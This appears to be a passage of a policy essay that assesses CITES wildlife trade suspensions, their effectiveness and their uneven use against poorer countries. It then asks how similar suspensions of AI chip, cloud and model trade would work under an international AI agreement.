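These costs can work against conservation. According to Andrew, the Conference recognised as early as 1992 that trade can benefit species as well as local people, and that without an incentive to keep wildlife, people may use its habitat for other things. A family that earns money from wild orchids has a reason to leave the forest standing. If a suspension removes that income for 15 years, the family may clear the land for crops, destroying the orchids the suspension was meant to protect.

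Laws passed under threat of suspension may also be harder to enforce. Challender and colleagues argue that people are less willing to obey wildlife laws they think unfair, and that officials who share this view enforce them badly and are more open to bribes. Their example is South Africa's 2009 moratorium on domestic trade in rhino horn. Rhino owners felt the government had not consulted them properly, and some owners, professional hunters and conservation officials later took part in poaching and illegal exports. The moratorium was a national measure, so it is only indirect evidence about suspensions, but a government that passes a law under threat of a CITES suspension may well have consulted even less.

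### Did the species recover?

There is almost no direct evidence that a suspension has caused a wild population to grow. Even for CITES as a whole, Challender and colleagues found few clearly verifiable successes and few attempts to compare what happened to a species with what would have happened without the treaty. They do not accept rising numbers of listed vertebrates as proof, because other conservation measures were in place at the same time.

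Andrew's study describes an earlier survey in which consultants asked specialists how effective CITES had been for 12 species. The specialists thought it had been effective for two, the hawksbill turtle and the Nile crocodile, and moderately effective for four. For the other six, they saw a minimal effect or not enough evidence. The sample was small, and the survey recorded only opinions. It also concerned the effect of listing a species, which applies to all countries, rather than the effect of suspending trade with one country.

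The 2016 review is the most useful source on the suspensions themselves because it gives the condition of each population after years without legal trade. Trade in the Belalanda chameleon of Madagascar had been suspended since 1995. Two decades later the species was critically endangered, its numbers were falling, and it lived in an area of about four square kilometres. Some people still collected it illegally, but the main threat was habitat loss, which customs controls cannot prevent.

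Angel's chameleon, also from Madagascar and also under suspension since 1995, had a stable population of more than 979,000. The reviewers thought a quota of 150 animals would do no harm. The suspension may have helped the species, or it may never have been needed. Nobody can tell, because no comparable population stayed open to trade.

Rwanda had 300 to 500 grey crowned cranes left, and their number was still falling. It had reported no trade in the species since joining CITES in 1981, so the suspension that began in 2013 had no legal trade to stop. The reviewers named domestic and illegal trade as the remaining threats.

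Mexico's suspension lasted only 17 days, so the vaquita is a poor test of what a long suspension can do. There were nearly 600 vaquitas in 1997. Surveys found between 8 and 13 in 2023 and between 6 and 8 in May 2024, and the Center for Biological Diversity put the number at about ten in October 2026. With so few animals, a difference of two or three between surveys may only reflect which ones surfaced near the boat.

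## Are powerful countries treated like weak ones?

All 31 suspensions that Voigt and Scanlon counted in early 2023 were against developing states. Roughly three quarters of the parties are developing countries, so some imbalance is expected, but chance cannot account for all of it. If suspensions fell on parties at random, a list of 26 countries, the length of the committee chair's 2022 list, would consist entirely of developing countries less than one time in a thousand.

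Poorer countries might face trade suspensions more often because their administrations are weaker, they export the wildlife that richer countries buy, or they have less political influence. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Counting the suspensions in force also overstates the imbalance, because the count mostly captures long ones. Italy's 1992 suspension lasted about a year and would have appeared on one or two annual lists, while the suspension on birdwing butterflies from the Solomon Islands has been on every list since 1995. Mexico, a member of the G20 and the OECD, was suspended from all commercial trade weeks after Voigt and Scanlon wrote, but the suspension lasted 17 days, so most annual counts would have missed it. Larger economies do face suspensions, and the recorded ones were lifted quickly.

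### Weak administrations and exporting countries

At SC77 in November 2023, the committee suspended commercial trade with Comoros, Congo, Dominica, Libya, Oman and Sierra Leone because of their laws, according to IISD. Weak administration plausibly explains most of these suspensions. Cordonier Segger, Wardell and Harrington write in *Introduction* that implementing treaties like CITES is especially hard for developing countries with few scientists, staff and funds. Oman fits this explanation less well because it is a fairly wealthy oil exporter. Delegates added Oman to the list during the meeting and removed Ecuador and Mongolia.

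The rule on annual reports leaves less room for influence. At the same meeting, the committee told the Secretariat to check whether 20 parties had sent no report for three consecutive years, and to announce a suspension of commercial trade with any that had no adequate excuse. Australia was among the 20, along with Somalia, Eritrea and Togo. All of them faced the same test and penalty, although Australia could presumably compile a late report much more easily than Somalia.

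Most suspensions come from the Review of Significant Trade, which examines exports, and the biggest importers are mostly not the countries under review. The Congressional Research Service describes the United States as historically one of the largest importers of wildlife, and also names China, Germany and the Netherlands. For an Appendix II species, the treaty requires the exporting country to show that the trade is sustainable, but requires the importing country only to see the export permit. A rich country can therefore buy from an overharvested population for years without being reviewed.

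The review leaves poorer countries with most of the duties that can lead to a suspension. The parties probably didn't design it to favour buyers, since it is sensible to ask the country where the animals live how many there are.

Countries with an interest in a species can also opt out of its listing by entering a reservation. As of May 2025, Iceland had 23 reservations and Norway 11, all for marine species, according to the Congressional Research Service. Small countries enter reservations too (Palau had 37), so the option is not limited to powerful ones. But a fishing nation with a reservation can lawfully continue some trade that would put a country without one in breach.

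### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The SC77 cases against the EU and the UK were about captive breeding, of highly endangered parrots in the EU and birds of prey in the UK. CITES relaxes its controls on Appendix I animals bred in captivity, but facilities that breed them commercially are supposed to register with the Secretariat. The Secretariat said neither party was following the registration rules properly.

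Both governments argued that their own systems were good enough. The EU said it examined each export individually, which it considered stricter than a general check of the breeding facility. The UK said its routine enforcement, including DNA tests of parentage, had uncovered the breeder the Secretariat cited. It also called the registration process "unnecessarily complex" and pointed out that parties interpret the rules differently.

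The EU objected more broadly that compliance cases should concern specific transactions, not a whole legal system. New Zealand replied that a system or process can be noncompliant too, and Indonesia objected to the idea that some parties' systems might be "better" than the CITES rules. If the committee had accepted the EU's argument, it would have had trouble justifying the National Legislation Project, which grades whole legal systems. Three days after the EU's objection, the committee suspended trade with the six countries whose laws were inadequate.

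Scanlon has some sympathy with the objections. He thinks reasonable differences of interpretation should rarely become compliance cases, and that the Secretariat departed from past practice in how it brought the UK and China cases. The peregrine falcon, the bird in the UK case, is rated "least concern" on IUCN's Red List, so it was an odd choice for a committee with so little time.

The EU and the UK nevertheless lost when a simple majority voted to adopt the findings of noncompliance. The committee urged both to register their facilities. It also asked all parties to accept commercial imports of captive-bred Appendix I animals only from registered breeders.

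This is a much milder measure than a suspension. A registered falcon breeder in Britain could keep exporting, whereas the clam dealer in the Solomon Islands could not use a valid permit because of doubts about the country's whole trade. The practical argument for the difference is that a foreign customs officer can check a British permit against the register and, if the British authorities are reliable, let the bird in. If the officer has reason to doubt the authorities themselves, a register is less help, and a broad suspension may be the only safe measure.

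A state that can correct itself may also need only a finding of noncompliance, rather than a suspension, to do so. This is the best reply to the charge of bias, but it fits poorly with the compliance guide, under which the committee should take a country's limited capacity into account. That is a reason for patience with poor countries, while a rich country that stays noncompliant has fewer excuses. If the EU declined to register its breeders for another ten years, it would fit the guide's test for suspension, "no intention to achieve compliance", better than a government that can't afford to hire a biologist.

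Germany had to explain two lapses at SC77. The first was the import of parrots from Dominica during a trade suspension. Germany defended the import as a rescue but acknowledged that parties should not breach a suspension without the committee's consent. The second was the export of Spix's macaws to India, although Brazil had asked in a 2001 notification that no party issue permits for the species without consulting it. Germany said it had overlooked the notification, and Germany and Brazil both reported useful talks. Overlooking a notice is the kind of administrative failure that puts poorer countries on the compliance agenda, but two incidents are far from a persistent pattern.

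The China case concerned imports of live Asian elephants from Laos. Some of the problems dated from 2014 and 2015 and involved doubts about whether the animals were really "bred in captivity". The Secretariat sent a technical mission in July 2023, but China had voluntarily stopped importing elephants in 2019. Suspending that trade would have had no effect, so the case is weak evidence of whether the committee would act against China over a trade China wanted to continue. Laos, the exporter, had all its commercial trade suspended, though for many failings besides those involving elephants.

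### India and Vantara

India's case involved a trade that was still going on. Vantara is a private zoo and rescue centre in Gujarat, founded by Anant Ambani of the conglomerate Reliance Industries. According to Mongabay India, it has acquired more than 40,000 imported animals, including cheetahs, chimpanzees and orangutans. *CITES CoP20*, Jones's account for the charity Born Free, puts the collection at over 50,000 animals from more than 2,000 species.

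The Secretariat first raised India's live-animal imports at the 77th meeting of the CITES Standing Committee (SC77), where it proposed a mission to the country. The United States doubted that the Secretariat had identified a specific breach, and Canada thought letters might be enough. The committee asked the Secretariat to work with India to identify specific problems and report back.

The Secretariat visited Vantara in September 2025. The Wire's *After Vantara Visit, CITES Raps India* reports that the visit followed allegations of discrepancies in imports from countries including Congo and Mexico, and press reports that Vantara's demand might be fuelling illegal trade. That same month, India's Supreme Court accepted the findings of a special investigation team, cleared Vantara of wrongdoing and closed the matter.

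In early November the Secretariat recommended that India stop importing Appendix I animals until it improved its checks on where they came from. The Secretariat had found inconsistencies in the import records and saw a risk that some wild-caught animals were being traded as captive-bred. India replied that nobody had shown any noncompliance, and accused the Secretariat of breaking the compliance guide's rules on consultation. In a letter described in Northeast Now's *CITES decision on India*, India's Management Authority said the draft mission report had arrived only on 28 or 29 October, less than four weeks before the committee met.

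On 23 November, the day before CoP20 opened, the United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Kuwait and Kenya called the proposed halt to India's wildlife imports "premature". Firstpost's *UN body drops call to restrict India’s wildlife imports* also lists Japan among India's supporters. Belgium, the EU, the UK and Switzerland wanted to keep the recommendation, and Belgium said the volume of animals going to one facility was exceptional. The Secretariat withdrew the recommendation for lack of support.

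The committee did adopt other recommendations. India is to contact countries whose export permits look questionable, give its wildlife crime bureau enough staff, and report back in 2026. The United States also wanted softer wording for these recommendations.

Daniela Freyer of the German group Pro Wildlife, who attended the meeting, blamed "political bargaining" for the committee's decision. Meganne Natali, a legal consultant on wildlife crime, told Mongabay India that a precautionary measure is meant for exactly those cases where officials cannot yet tell whether the imports were legal. That is a sensible border policy, since many animals might arrive while the inquiry continues. But the guide reserves suspension for a persistent problem and a government with no intention of fixing it. India had let the inspectors in and had received the draft less than a month earlier. The committee was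 probably right if judged only by the guide.

It is unclear whether the committee would have been as careful with a weaker country. Bangladesh also received missions from the Secretariat, and at SC77 it welcomed the resulting report and accepted that it had work to do. It asked for the suspension of its bird trade to last only six months. The committee suspended commercial trade in all listed birds until Bangladesh could regulate the trade adequately, with a possible review at the next meeting. Bangladesh had cooperated at least as much as India. But the Secretariat had found gaps in Bangladesh's laws and poor controls at its ports, while in India it had mainly found transactions it could not explain. Bangladesh also agreed to the measure, perhaps because it saw little chance of defeating it.

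Other small countries have fared better than Bangladesh. At SC77, Suriname's trade in live birds drew the same mild response that India received. After a mission on its exports of African teak, Cameroon got a list of reforms and a reporting deadline but no new suspension. Less powerful countries can therefore be treated patiently too, although many governments asked for patience with India, while China supported only a shorter suspension for Bangladesh.

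### Cambodia and its buyers

Cambodia is not a powerful country, but it has powerful customers for its long-tailed macaques. In July 2024, the Animals Committee questioned the birth rates that Cambodian farms reported for the species. By December, it was saying that farms could not regularly sustain such rates. On 14 January 2025, the Secretariat recommended suspending the trade, according to Mongabay's *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025).

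On 3 February, the United States asked the Standing Committee to postpone any decision with immediate effects so that the new Trump administration could familiarise itself with CITES. The committee took up the proposed suspension of Cambodian monkey exports the next day. Mongabay's *CITES rejects proposed suspension of Cambodian monkey exports* (2025) calls the US request unprecedented. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had spent five years investigating whether Cambodian farms were laundering wild monkeys, and had given the committee information for the case. The evidence was disputed. An American court had acquitted a Cambodian wildlife official of smuggling in 2024, and Cambodia objected to the use of data it had not agreed to share.

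Japan, speaking first and on behalf of Asia, said the proposal to suspend trade in Cambodian monkeys did not follow CITES procedure because the Animals Committee had not itself decided to recommend a suspension. China said singling out Cambodia was premature. Canada acknowledged that its laboratories buy the monkeys, and said that officials verify each import and that its veterinary experts were comfortable with some of Cambodia's figures. Poland had favoured a suspension but accepted a compromise that gave Cambodia until November to host inspections and hand over breeding records.

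The chair called on only one observer, the National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), an American lobby group. NABR's board includes a vice president of Charles River Laboratories, which has bought Cambodian macaques. NABR said it and many others had not had enough time to study the evidence. Afterwards, NABR (2025) praised the committee for allowing a fair, science-based review.

None of this proves that the buyers' interests decided the outcome. Japan's procedural point could be right even though Japan buys monkeys. The Secretariat's view also became more favourable to Cambodia during the year. Its November report described customs and inspection procedures as "well-coordinated", according to NABR's *CITES Standing Committee Issues Assessment of Long-Tailed Macaque Monkey Breeding Practices* (2025). Rise for Animals' *CITES sides with industry* criticises the Secretariat for going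 within months from urging a suspension to proposing that Cambodia leave the review.

Later evidence makes the leniency look less wise. Flynn reported that in its October 2026 assessment, the Secretariat found insufficient evidence that Cambodia had fully carried out any of its six recommendations. Farms were still restocking with wild macaques, even though nobody had surveyed the wild population. Cambodia appeared to think that monkeys caught in public areas did not count as wild, although the Secretariat had corrected this several times. When the Secretariat asked for copies of all export permits, Cambodia sent five samples. It had also postponed a microchipping programme from 2026 to 2028.

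Laos was treated more strictly over the same species. According to CITES, the Standing Committee suspended its macaque exports in January 2016 because it had not carried out the Animals Committee's recommendations. The suspension lasted until 2022. In early 2025 it was fair to distinguish between the two countries, since Cambodia had answered the committee's questions and was contesting the findings. By October 2026, however, Cambodia had also not carried out recommendations made to it.

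SC81 took place the following month. A short ATC News notice, *CITES strengthens wildlife trade controls, anti-trafficking measures at Geneva meeting* (2026), mentions decisions to strengthen enforcement but gives no outcome for Cambodia or India.

### Why some suspensions cost more to impose

The countries that carry out a suspension are the suspended country's customers, so the suspension harms them too. World trade in live primates was worth more than $516 million in 2023, according to UN figures cited by Mongabay. The United States bought $122 million of this and Japan $96 million, together about 42% of the total.

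As an invented example, suppose a country's laboratories buy 1,000 monkeys a year from one supplier at $5,000 each. After a suspension, they can find only 700 elsewhere, at $8,000 each. They pay $2.1 million more for those 700 and go without the other 300, which may delay drug trials. The country's government therefore has a reason to ask for more evidence before it agrees to the suspension, while it can support suspending trade in chameleons from Niger at almost no cost.

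Buyers also have to trust each other to stop importing. If one country quietly continues, its laboratories get the monkeys, possibly at a discount, while everyone else pays more. CITES does not systematically check for this, so a government that expects others to cheat has another reason to vote against a suspension. If the target is a country like India or China, the government also has to consider its other dealings with that country.

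This helps explain why so many of the long-running suspensions in the 2016 review concerned trade that hardly anybody wanted. West African rosewood is an exception, because it is valuable. By November 2023, eight countries were under suspension for it, and another eight had set their own export quotas at zero. But buyers could switch to other timber more easily than a laboratory can change the species in a drug trial.

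The Secretariat's budget may also affect which cases it can bring. At the February 2025 meeting, the United States, Japan, Kuwait, Kenya and Senegal opposed recommending a bigger budget to the Conference, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025* (2025). The United States then proposed a budget with no nominal growth at CoP20. A tight budget is more likely to delay missions like the one to India than checks for missing annual reports, which need little more than a list of who has filed. Cuts would therefore tend to leave the committee with the cases in which countries with weak administrations do worst.

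### When one large market acts alone

In the 1990s the United States used access to its own market, under the Pelly Amendment, to pressure targets that CITES's collective procedure could not easily handle. The law lets the president restrict imports from a country even if that country has not broken the conservation agreement in question.

Japan was the main buyer of hawksbill turtle shell. The hawksbill was in Appendix I, but Japan had entered a reservation, so its imports did not violate CITES and the Standing Committee had no breach to act on. In March 1991 the US government certified that the trade was undermining the treaty, which allowed the president to impose sanctions. Japan agreed to end its imports by the end of 1992 and withdrew its reservation in 1994, without the United States having to block any Japanese goods.

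Taiwan could not join CITES because most countries do not recognise it as a state. The United States judged that Taiwan had not done enough to stop the trade in rhinoceros horn and tiger parts, and banned imports of its wildlife products from August 1994 until mid-1995. The ban covered goods such as reptile-leather shoes and bags, coral jewellery and live fish, worth more than $20 million a year. Most of the businesses that lost sales, like the bootmakers in Mexico, had no part in the trade that prompted the ban. Taiwan strengthened its wildlife law in late 1994, while the ban was in force.

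The US threat to Japan and ban on Taiwan gave CITES a force that its recommendations lacked. Both governments had a lot of other trade with the United States to protect, and unlike India in Samarkand, neither could rely on other governments to get the measure dropped. But the United States also chose whom to punish. It certified both China and Taiwan but spared China, officially because China had made more progress. China was also a much larger trading partner, so the sanctions were unequal in the same way that critics say the committee's suspensions are.

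A country with a large market can also decline to act, as the United States has done over macaques. IUCN has listed the long-tailed macaque as endangered since 2022, after a decline of at least 50% over 30 years. Listing the species under the US Endangered Species Act could have restricted imports into the United States, the largest buyer, without a decision from the Standing Committee. Mongabay's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service had twice declined to consider such a listing.

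## How does trade in AI chips and services differ from wildlife trade?

The United States had influence in the hawksbill and macaque cases because it was a large buyer, but its influence in AI comes mainly from what it sells. American companies design most of the specialised processors, or AI chips, that developers use to train and run advanced AI models. They also sell AI services, which give customers in other countries remote access to computing power or to the models. If the members of an AI agreement copied the CITES procedure, they would suspend sales of these chips and services.

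### Losing a supplier

Most countries under a CITES suspension are exporters that lose their foreign buyers. The Solomon Islands, for example, loses the money that aquarium suppliers would have paid for its clams. A country that could no longer import AI chips would have a reason to make its own, and it could fund that work with the money it would have spent on imports. An exporter under a CITES suspension has no similar way to replace its foreign buyers.

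China is the main example. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and Chinese companies have since expanded their own production. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026), Huawei had overtaken the American company Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by April, at least by the chips' rated speed. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) reported that domestic chips made up more than half of the Chinese market, although Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

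China's supply of AI chips is still short. Huawei's 910C chip had sold out by August, and domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (roughly, "Huawei doesn't have enough AI chips to sell", 2026) explains the shortage. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, has become expensive, and quotes for one new Huawei card rose by 20% to 50% in two months. Chinese factories also lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits. A Huawei executive admitted that the country could not make enough advanced chips for both phones and AI.

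The US restrictions have therefore slowed China while giving its chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia told investors in August that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and software developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released tools that let programmers use the same code on Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Once Chinese developers have switched away from Nvidia, an offer to restore its sales will be worth less to them.

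There is also little legal trade with China left to suspend. In January 2026, the United States began to consider exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The conditions include sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on customers and remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In the quarter ending in late July, Nvidia's sales under this arrangement were less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, according to 虎嗅网. Nvidia did not sell all the chips it had permission to export, and told investors that it was hard to offer a competitive product that both governments would approve.

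A threat to stop chip sales to China would have little effect today. An AI agreement would probably have to open the trade first, so that China had something to lose. CITES has had the same problem with countries such as Comoros, which had given up its reptile trade and had no reason to meet the conditions for resuming it.

If the United States broke the agreement, the other members could hardly deny it chips that its own companies design. They could instead withhold manufacturing or equipment, or refuse to buy American AI services. Refusing to buy would work much like a CITES suspension, because it would take customers away from an exporter.

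Despite these differences, a suspension can reduce the harm directly in both trades, even if the government never gives in. If nobody will import giant clams from the Solomon Islands, divers have less reason to take them from the reef. If a country can't import chips, it has less computing power for whatever training the agreement forbids. The pressure on Mexico worked differently, since stopping shipments of leather boots did not directly protect the vaquita. Trade was also not the main threat to some of the species under suspension, such as the Belalanda chameleon, whereas training an advanced model always takes a lot of computing power. The direct effect should therefore be larger for AI, as long as the country can't get its chips elsewhere.

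### A few suppliers

A CITES suspension can require action by as many as 184 other parties, each with its own customs service. Far fewer governments would have to act to stop the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced Nvidia chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the EUV lithography machines used to make them. South Korean companies make much of the memory used with AI chips.

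Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

These figures show who owns the chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all of theirs. A Chinese company can also rent computing power abroad without adding to China's 5%. To carry out a suspension, governments would therefore need to know who was using a data centre as well as who owned it.

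With so few suppliers, it would be fairly easy to check whether each was observing a suspension, but any of them could make it ineffective. If the United States kept selling advanced chips to a suspended country, that country might get everything it needed, whereas a country that keeps buying clams from the Solomon Islands restores only one of the exporter's customers. The main suppliers would in effect each have a veto, whatever the agreement's voting rules. CITES came close to this problem with Cambodia's macaques, because so much of the demand for live primates came from the United States and Japan.

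The United States has reduced its dependence on other governments' consent by applying its own law abroad. A rule from its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended US controls to some foreign-made chipmaking equipment (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024). A treaty body could rely on this power only if the United States agreed to use it on the body's behalf.

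Taiwan could not join CITES and probably could not join an AI treaty either. Its exclusion mattered under CITES because Taiwan was a target of sanctions, whereas the members of an AI treaty would need Taiwan's help to carry sanctions out.

Control over manufacturing doesn't determine where the chips end up. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain. Epoch's other numbers imply that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly one million H100s at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, so another 100,000 H100s would have added about a tenth. Smuggling on that scale is serious, but far too small to bring China level with the big American companies.

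Chips can also reach a restricted company without crossing its country's border. According to Quartz (2026), it was unclear in May 2026 whether Chinese companies with operations in places such as Malaysia had bought some of Nvidia's best chips through their subsidiaries without licences. BIS (2026) stated in guidance that an older licence requirement still applied to any buyer that was headquartered in China or had a parent company headquartered there. Companies had become unsure about this because BIS had stopped enforcing a different set of rules the year before.

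In November 2026, BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. The CITES committee used similar reasoning when it suspended rosewood exports from several neighbouring countries at once. Both measures place some of the burden on honest traders, but the American rule exempts qualifying companies with US headquarters. A Malaysian data-centre operator therefore needs a licence where an American competitor in Malaysia may not.

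### Chips already delivered

A data centre can keep using the chips it has after imports stop, whereas an aquarium supplier that can't import clams eventually runs out of them to sell. The CITES rule against accepting permits issued before a suspension wouldn't solve this problem, because it stops only shipments that have not yet crossed the border.

How much this matters depends on whether an agreement concerns a country's position relative to others or its absolute capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Suppose a country owns the equivalent of one million H100s, or 5% of the world total, when a suspension begins, and the rest of the world keeps tripling its stock every year. The table shows what happens if the country gets no new chips, and what happens if its own factories add the equivalent of 500,000 H100s a year.

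| Years since the suspension | Rest of the world (H100 equivalents) | Country with no new chips | Country with its own factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 million | 1 million (5.0%) | 1 million (5.0%) |
| 1 | 57 million | 1 million (1.7%) | 1.5 million (2.6%) |
| 2 | 171 million | 1 million (0.6%) | 2 million (1.2%) |

In this example, the country quickly falls behind, even with its own factories. If its government mainly wants to compete for the most advanced models, the suspension will hurt within a year. But the country still has as much computing power as on the first day of the suspension. If one million chips are enough for the training that the agreement forbids, the country can continue that training, and better methods may let it do more each year with the same hardware.

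A long series of warnings would also give a government time to stock up on chips. Under CITES, an exporter can rush out a shipment of clams before a suspension, but it can't sell the same clams again. A chip bought during the warning period would remain useful for years.

Supplier countries have some influence over chips they have already sold, because most operators want more. The BIS guidance of May 2026 did not require legitimate data centres to stop using their existing chips, but the November rule is stricter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, explains that data centres already providing significant computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries have 90 days to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This gives operators that plan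 to expand good reason to comply, but it may not persuade those that already have all the chips they want.

### Services and published models

When a customer rents computing power in another country, the chips stay with the cloud company, which can cut off access immediately. A suspension of services could therefore be much faster than a suspension of goods. It would also stop a country that can't import chips from using the same chips remotely. BIS (2026) described its November rule as an effort to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

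The rule does this by controlling the sale of the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or have a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites. The control also applies if an operator later changes how it uses the chips.

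Cutting off access to a model can be faster still. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

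On 27 June, Anthropic announced that it could provide Mythos 5 to some customers again. Tech Policy Press reports that the commerce secretary's letter covered a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, according to MeriTalk.

One company suspended access worldwide on the day it received the order, without customs officers. But the suspension cut off far more people than the government had named, including American customers who were allowed to use the models. A suspension aimed at one country would be easier to apply than one aimed at all foreigners, since a company can check billing addresses and internet locations. Some users would still hide their location or buy access through a company in another country.

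The legal basis was also uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expressed doubt that using a hosted model, which stays on its developer's computers, counts as an "export" under American rules. In principle, the department could have put the models on its list of controlled items. The list had a category for model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, until the November rule removed it. CITES parties without adequate laws have a similar problem when the committee asks them to stop a trade. An AI agreement would probably need each supplier country to pass a clear law on access to models.

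No such law can restrict the use of a model whose weights are public. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it, and Khawam points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A suspended country could therefore keep using every open model it had already downloaded. It could also download new ones, unless the other members stopped their own companies from publishing them.

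The nearest equivalent in wildlife trade to an AI model that can be copied is an animal that breeds in captivity. After a country has exported enough parrots, foreign breeders may be able to supply the market without it. But parrots take years and much care to breed, whereas anyone can copy a model in the time it takes to download.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, because a country needs them to run a large model for many users or train it further. A suspension that covered models but not chip sales would accomplish much less.

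### Speed and stakes

The CITES procedure is slow even when it works as intended. An urgent decision between the committee's meetings can take 79 days. Anthropic lost and regained permission to provide its models in 18 days, and the world's AI computing power tripled in a single year. If a committee took two years to establish that a country's training runs broke the rules, the country would probably have already replaced the models they produced.

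The November rule shows how quickly a single government can act. BIS published it on 19 November and put it into effect the same day, then gave the public 60 days to comment. An international body would find it hard to act as quickly while giving the accused country a fair hearing.

Violations involving AI can also leave less time to respond. Wild populations usually decline over years, so a slow suspension may still help, although it may come too late for the vaquita. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, rests on the view that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. On that view, a procedure that waits until a problem is "unresolved and persistent" is useless against the worst violation, because there would be no second violation to deter. It could still help earlier, for instance against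 a government that failed to declare its data centres or refused an inspection.

How fast the procedure must be depends partly on whether that view is correct. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a wider range of risks from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including cyberattacks and mass job losses. An agreement covering these risks could survive some violations, as CITES has, so a slower procedure might be enough.

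AI suppliers also have much more money at stake. CITES estimated that legal trade in listed species was worth about $11.6 billion in total from 2016 to 2020. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was more than seven times that in one quarter of 2026. A government can stop importing chameleons from Niger with little loss, but its own companies would press it hard not to cut off a major chip customer, and it would want strong evidence before it did.

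The suspended country would also have more reason to bring a legal challenge. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade restricts bans on exports as well as imports. Countries that refuse to trade wildlife can invoke its conservation exceptions, but countries that withheld chips would more likely rely on Article XXI, which covers a member's essential security interests. Their case would be stronger if the suspended country had accepted the suspension procedure when it joined the AI agreement.

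Customers who are not the target of a suspension may also react. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites an industry source who said, after the June order, that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Published rules and a joint decision might reassure these buyers, since those in countries that kept to the agreement would have less to fear. They might also do the opposite by reminding every member that its supply depended on a committee's approval.

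### One government's rules

One country imposed the chip controls and the June order under its own law. No treaty body decides when they apply, and no agreement gives the affected countries a right to be heard. CITES suspensions also depend on national law, but the Standing Committee makes the same request to every party, and the country concerned learns what it must do for trade to resume.

The chip controls contain no such promise. According to Morrison Foerster, they are part of an effort to limit the computing power that companies based in China can obtain for advanced AI. The November rule covers a company because of where it is headquartered, whether or not it has done anything wrong. China could not get the controls lifted by passing a safety law or admitting inspectors. The American experience is therefore good evidence of how well a supplier can keep chips from another country, but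 very weak evidence of whether a country would change its behaviour to get them back.

The rules have also changed direction several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, eased sales of some chips to China in January 2026, and repealed most of the old rule in November while adding the new controls. A foreign government that wanted to qualify for more chips would have had to meet requirements that kept changing.

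Much of the American policy on AI models is secret. In early August, the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for releasing the most capable ones, but did not publish it. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name.

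The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. Critics of CITES complain that its committee skips steps in the compliance guide, but the government had no published guide to follow when it issued the June order.

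An international body would not necessarily do better. The American government acted within days on what it considered an urgent risk, and the restrictions ended less than three weeks later. But other governments had no part in the decision, although it affected their citizens. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that when countries act alone, they end up with different systems, and people evade the controls through the gaps between them. It recommends that the United States and its partners jointly control training, the use of models and cloud access, because an adversary would find it much harder to evade all three.

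### Proposals that make access conditional

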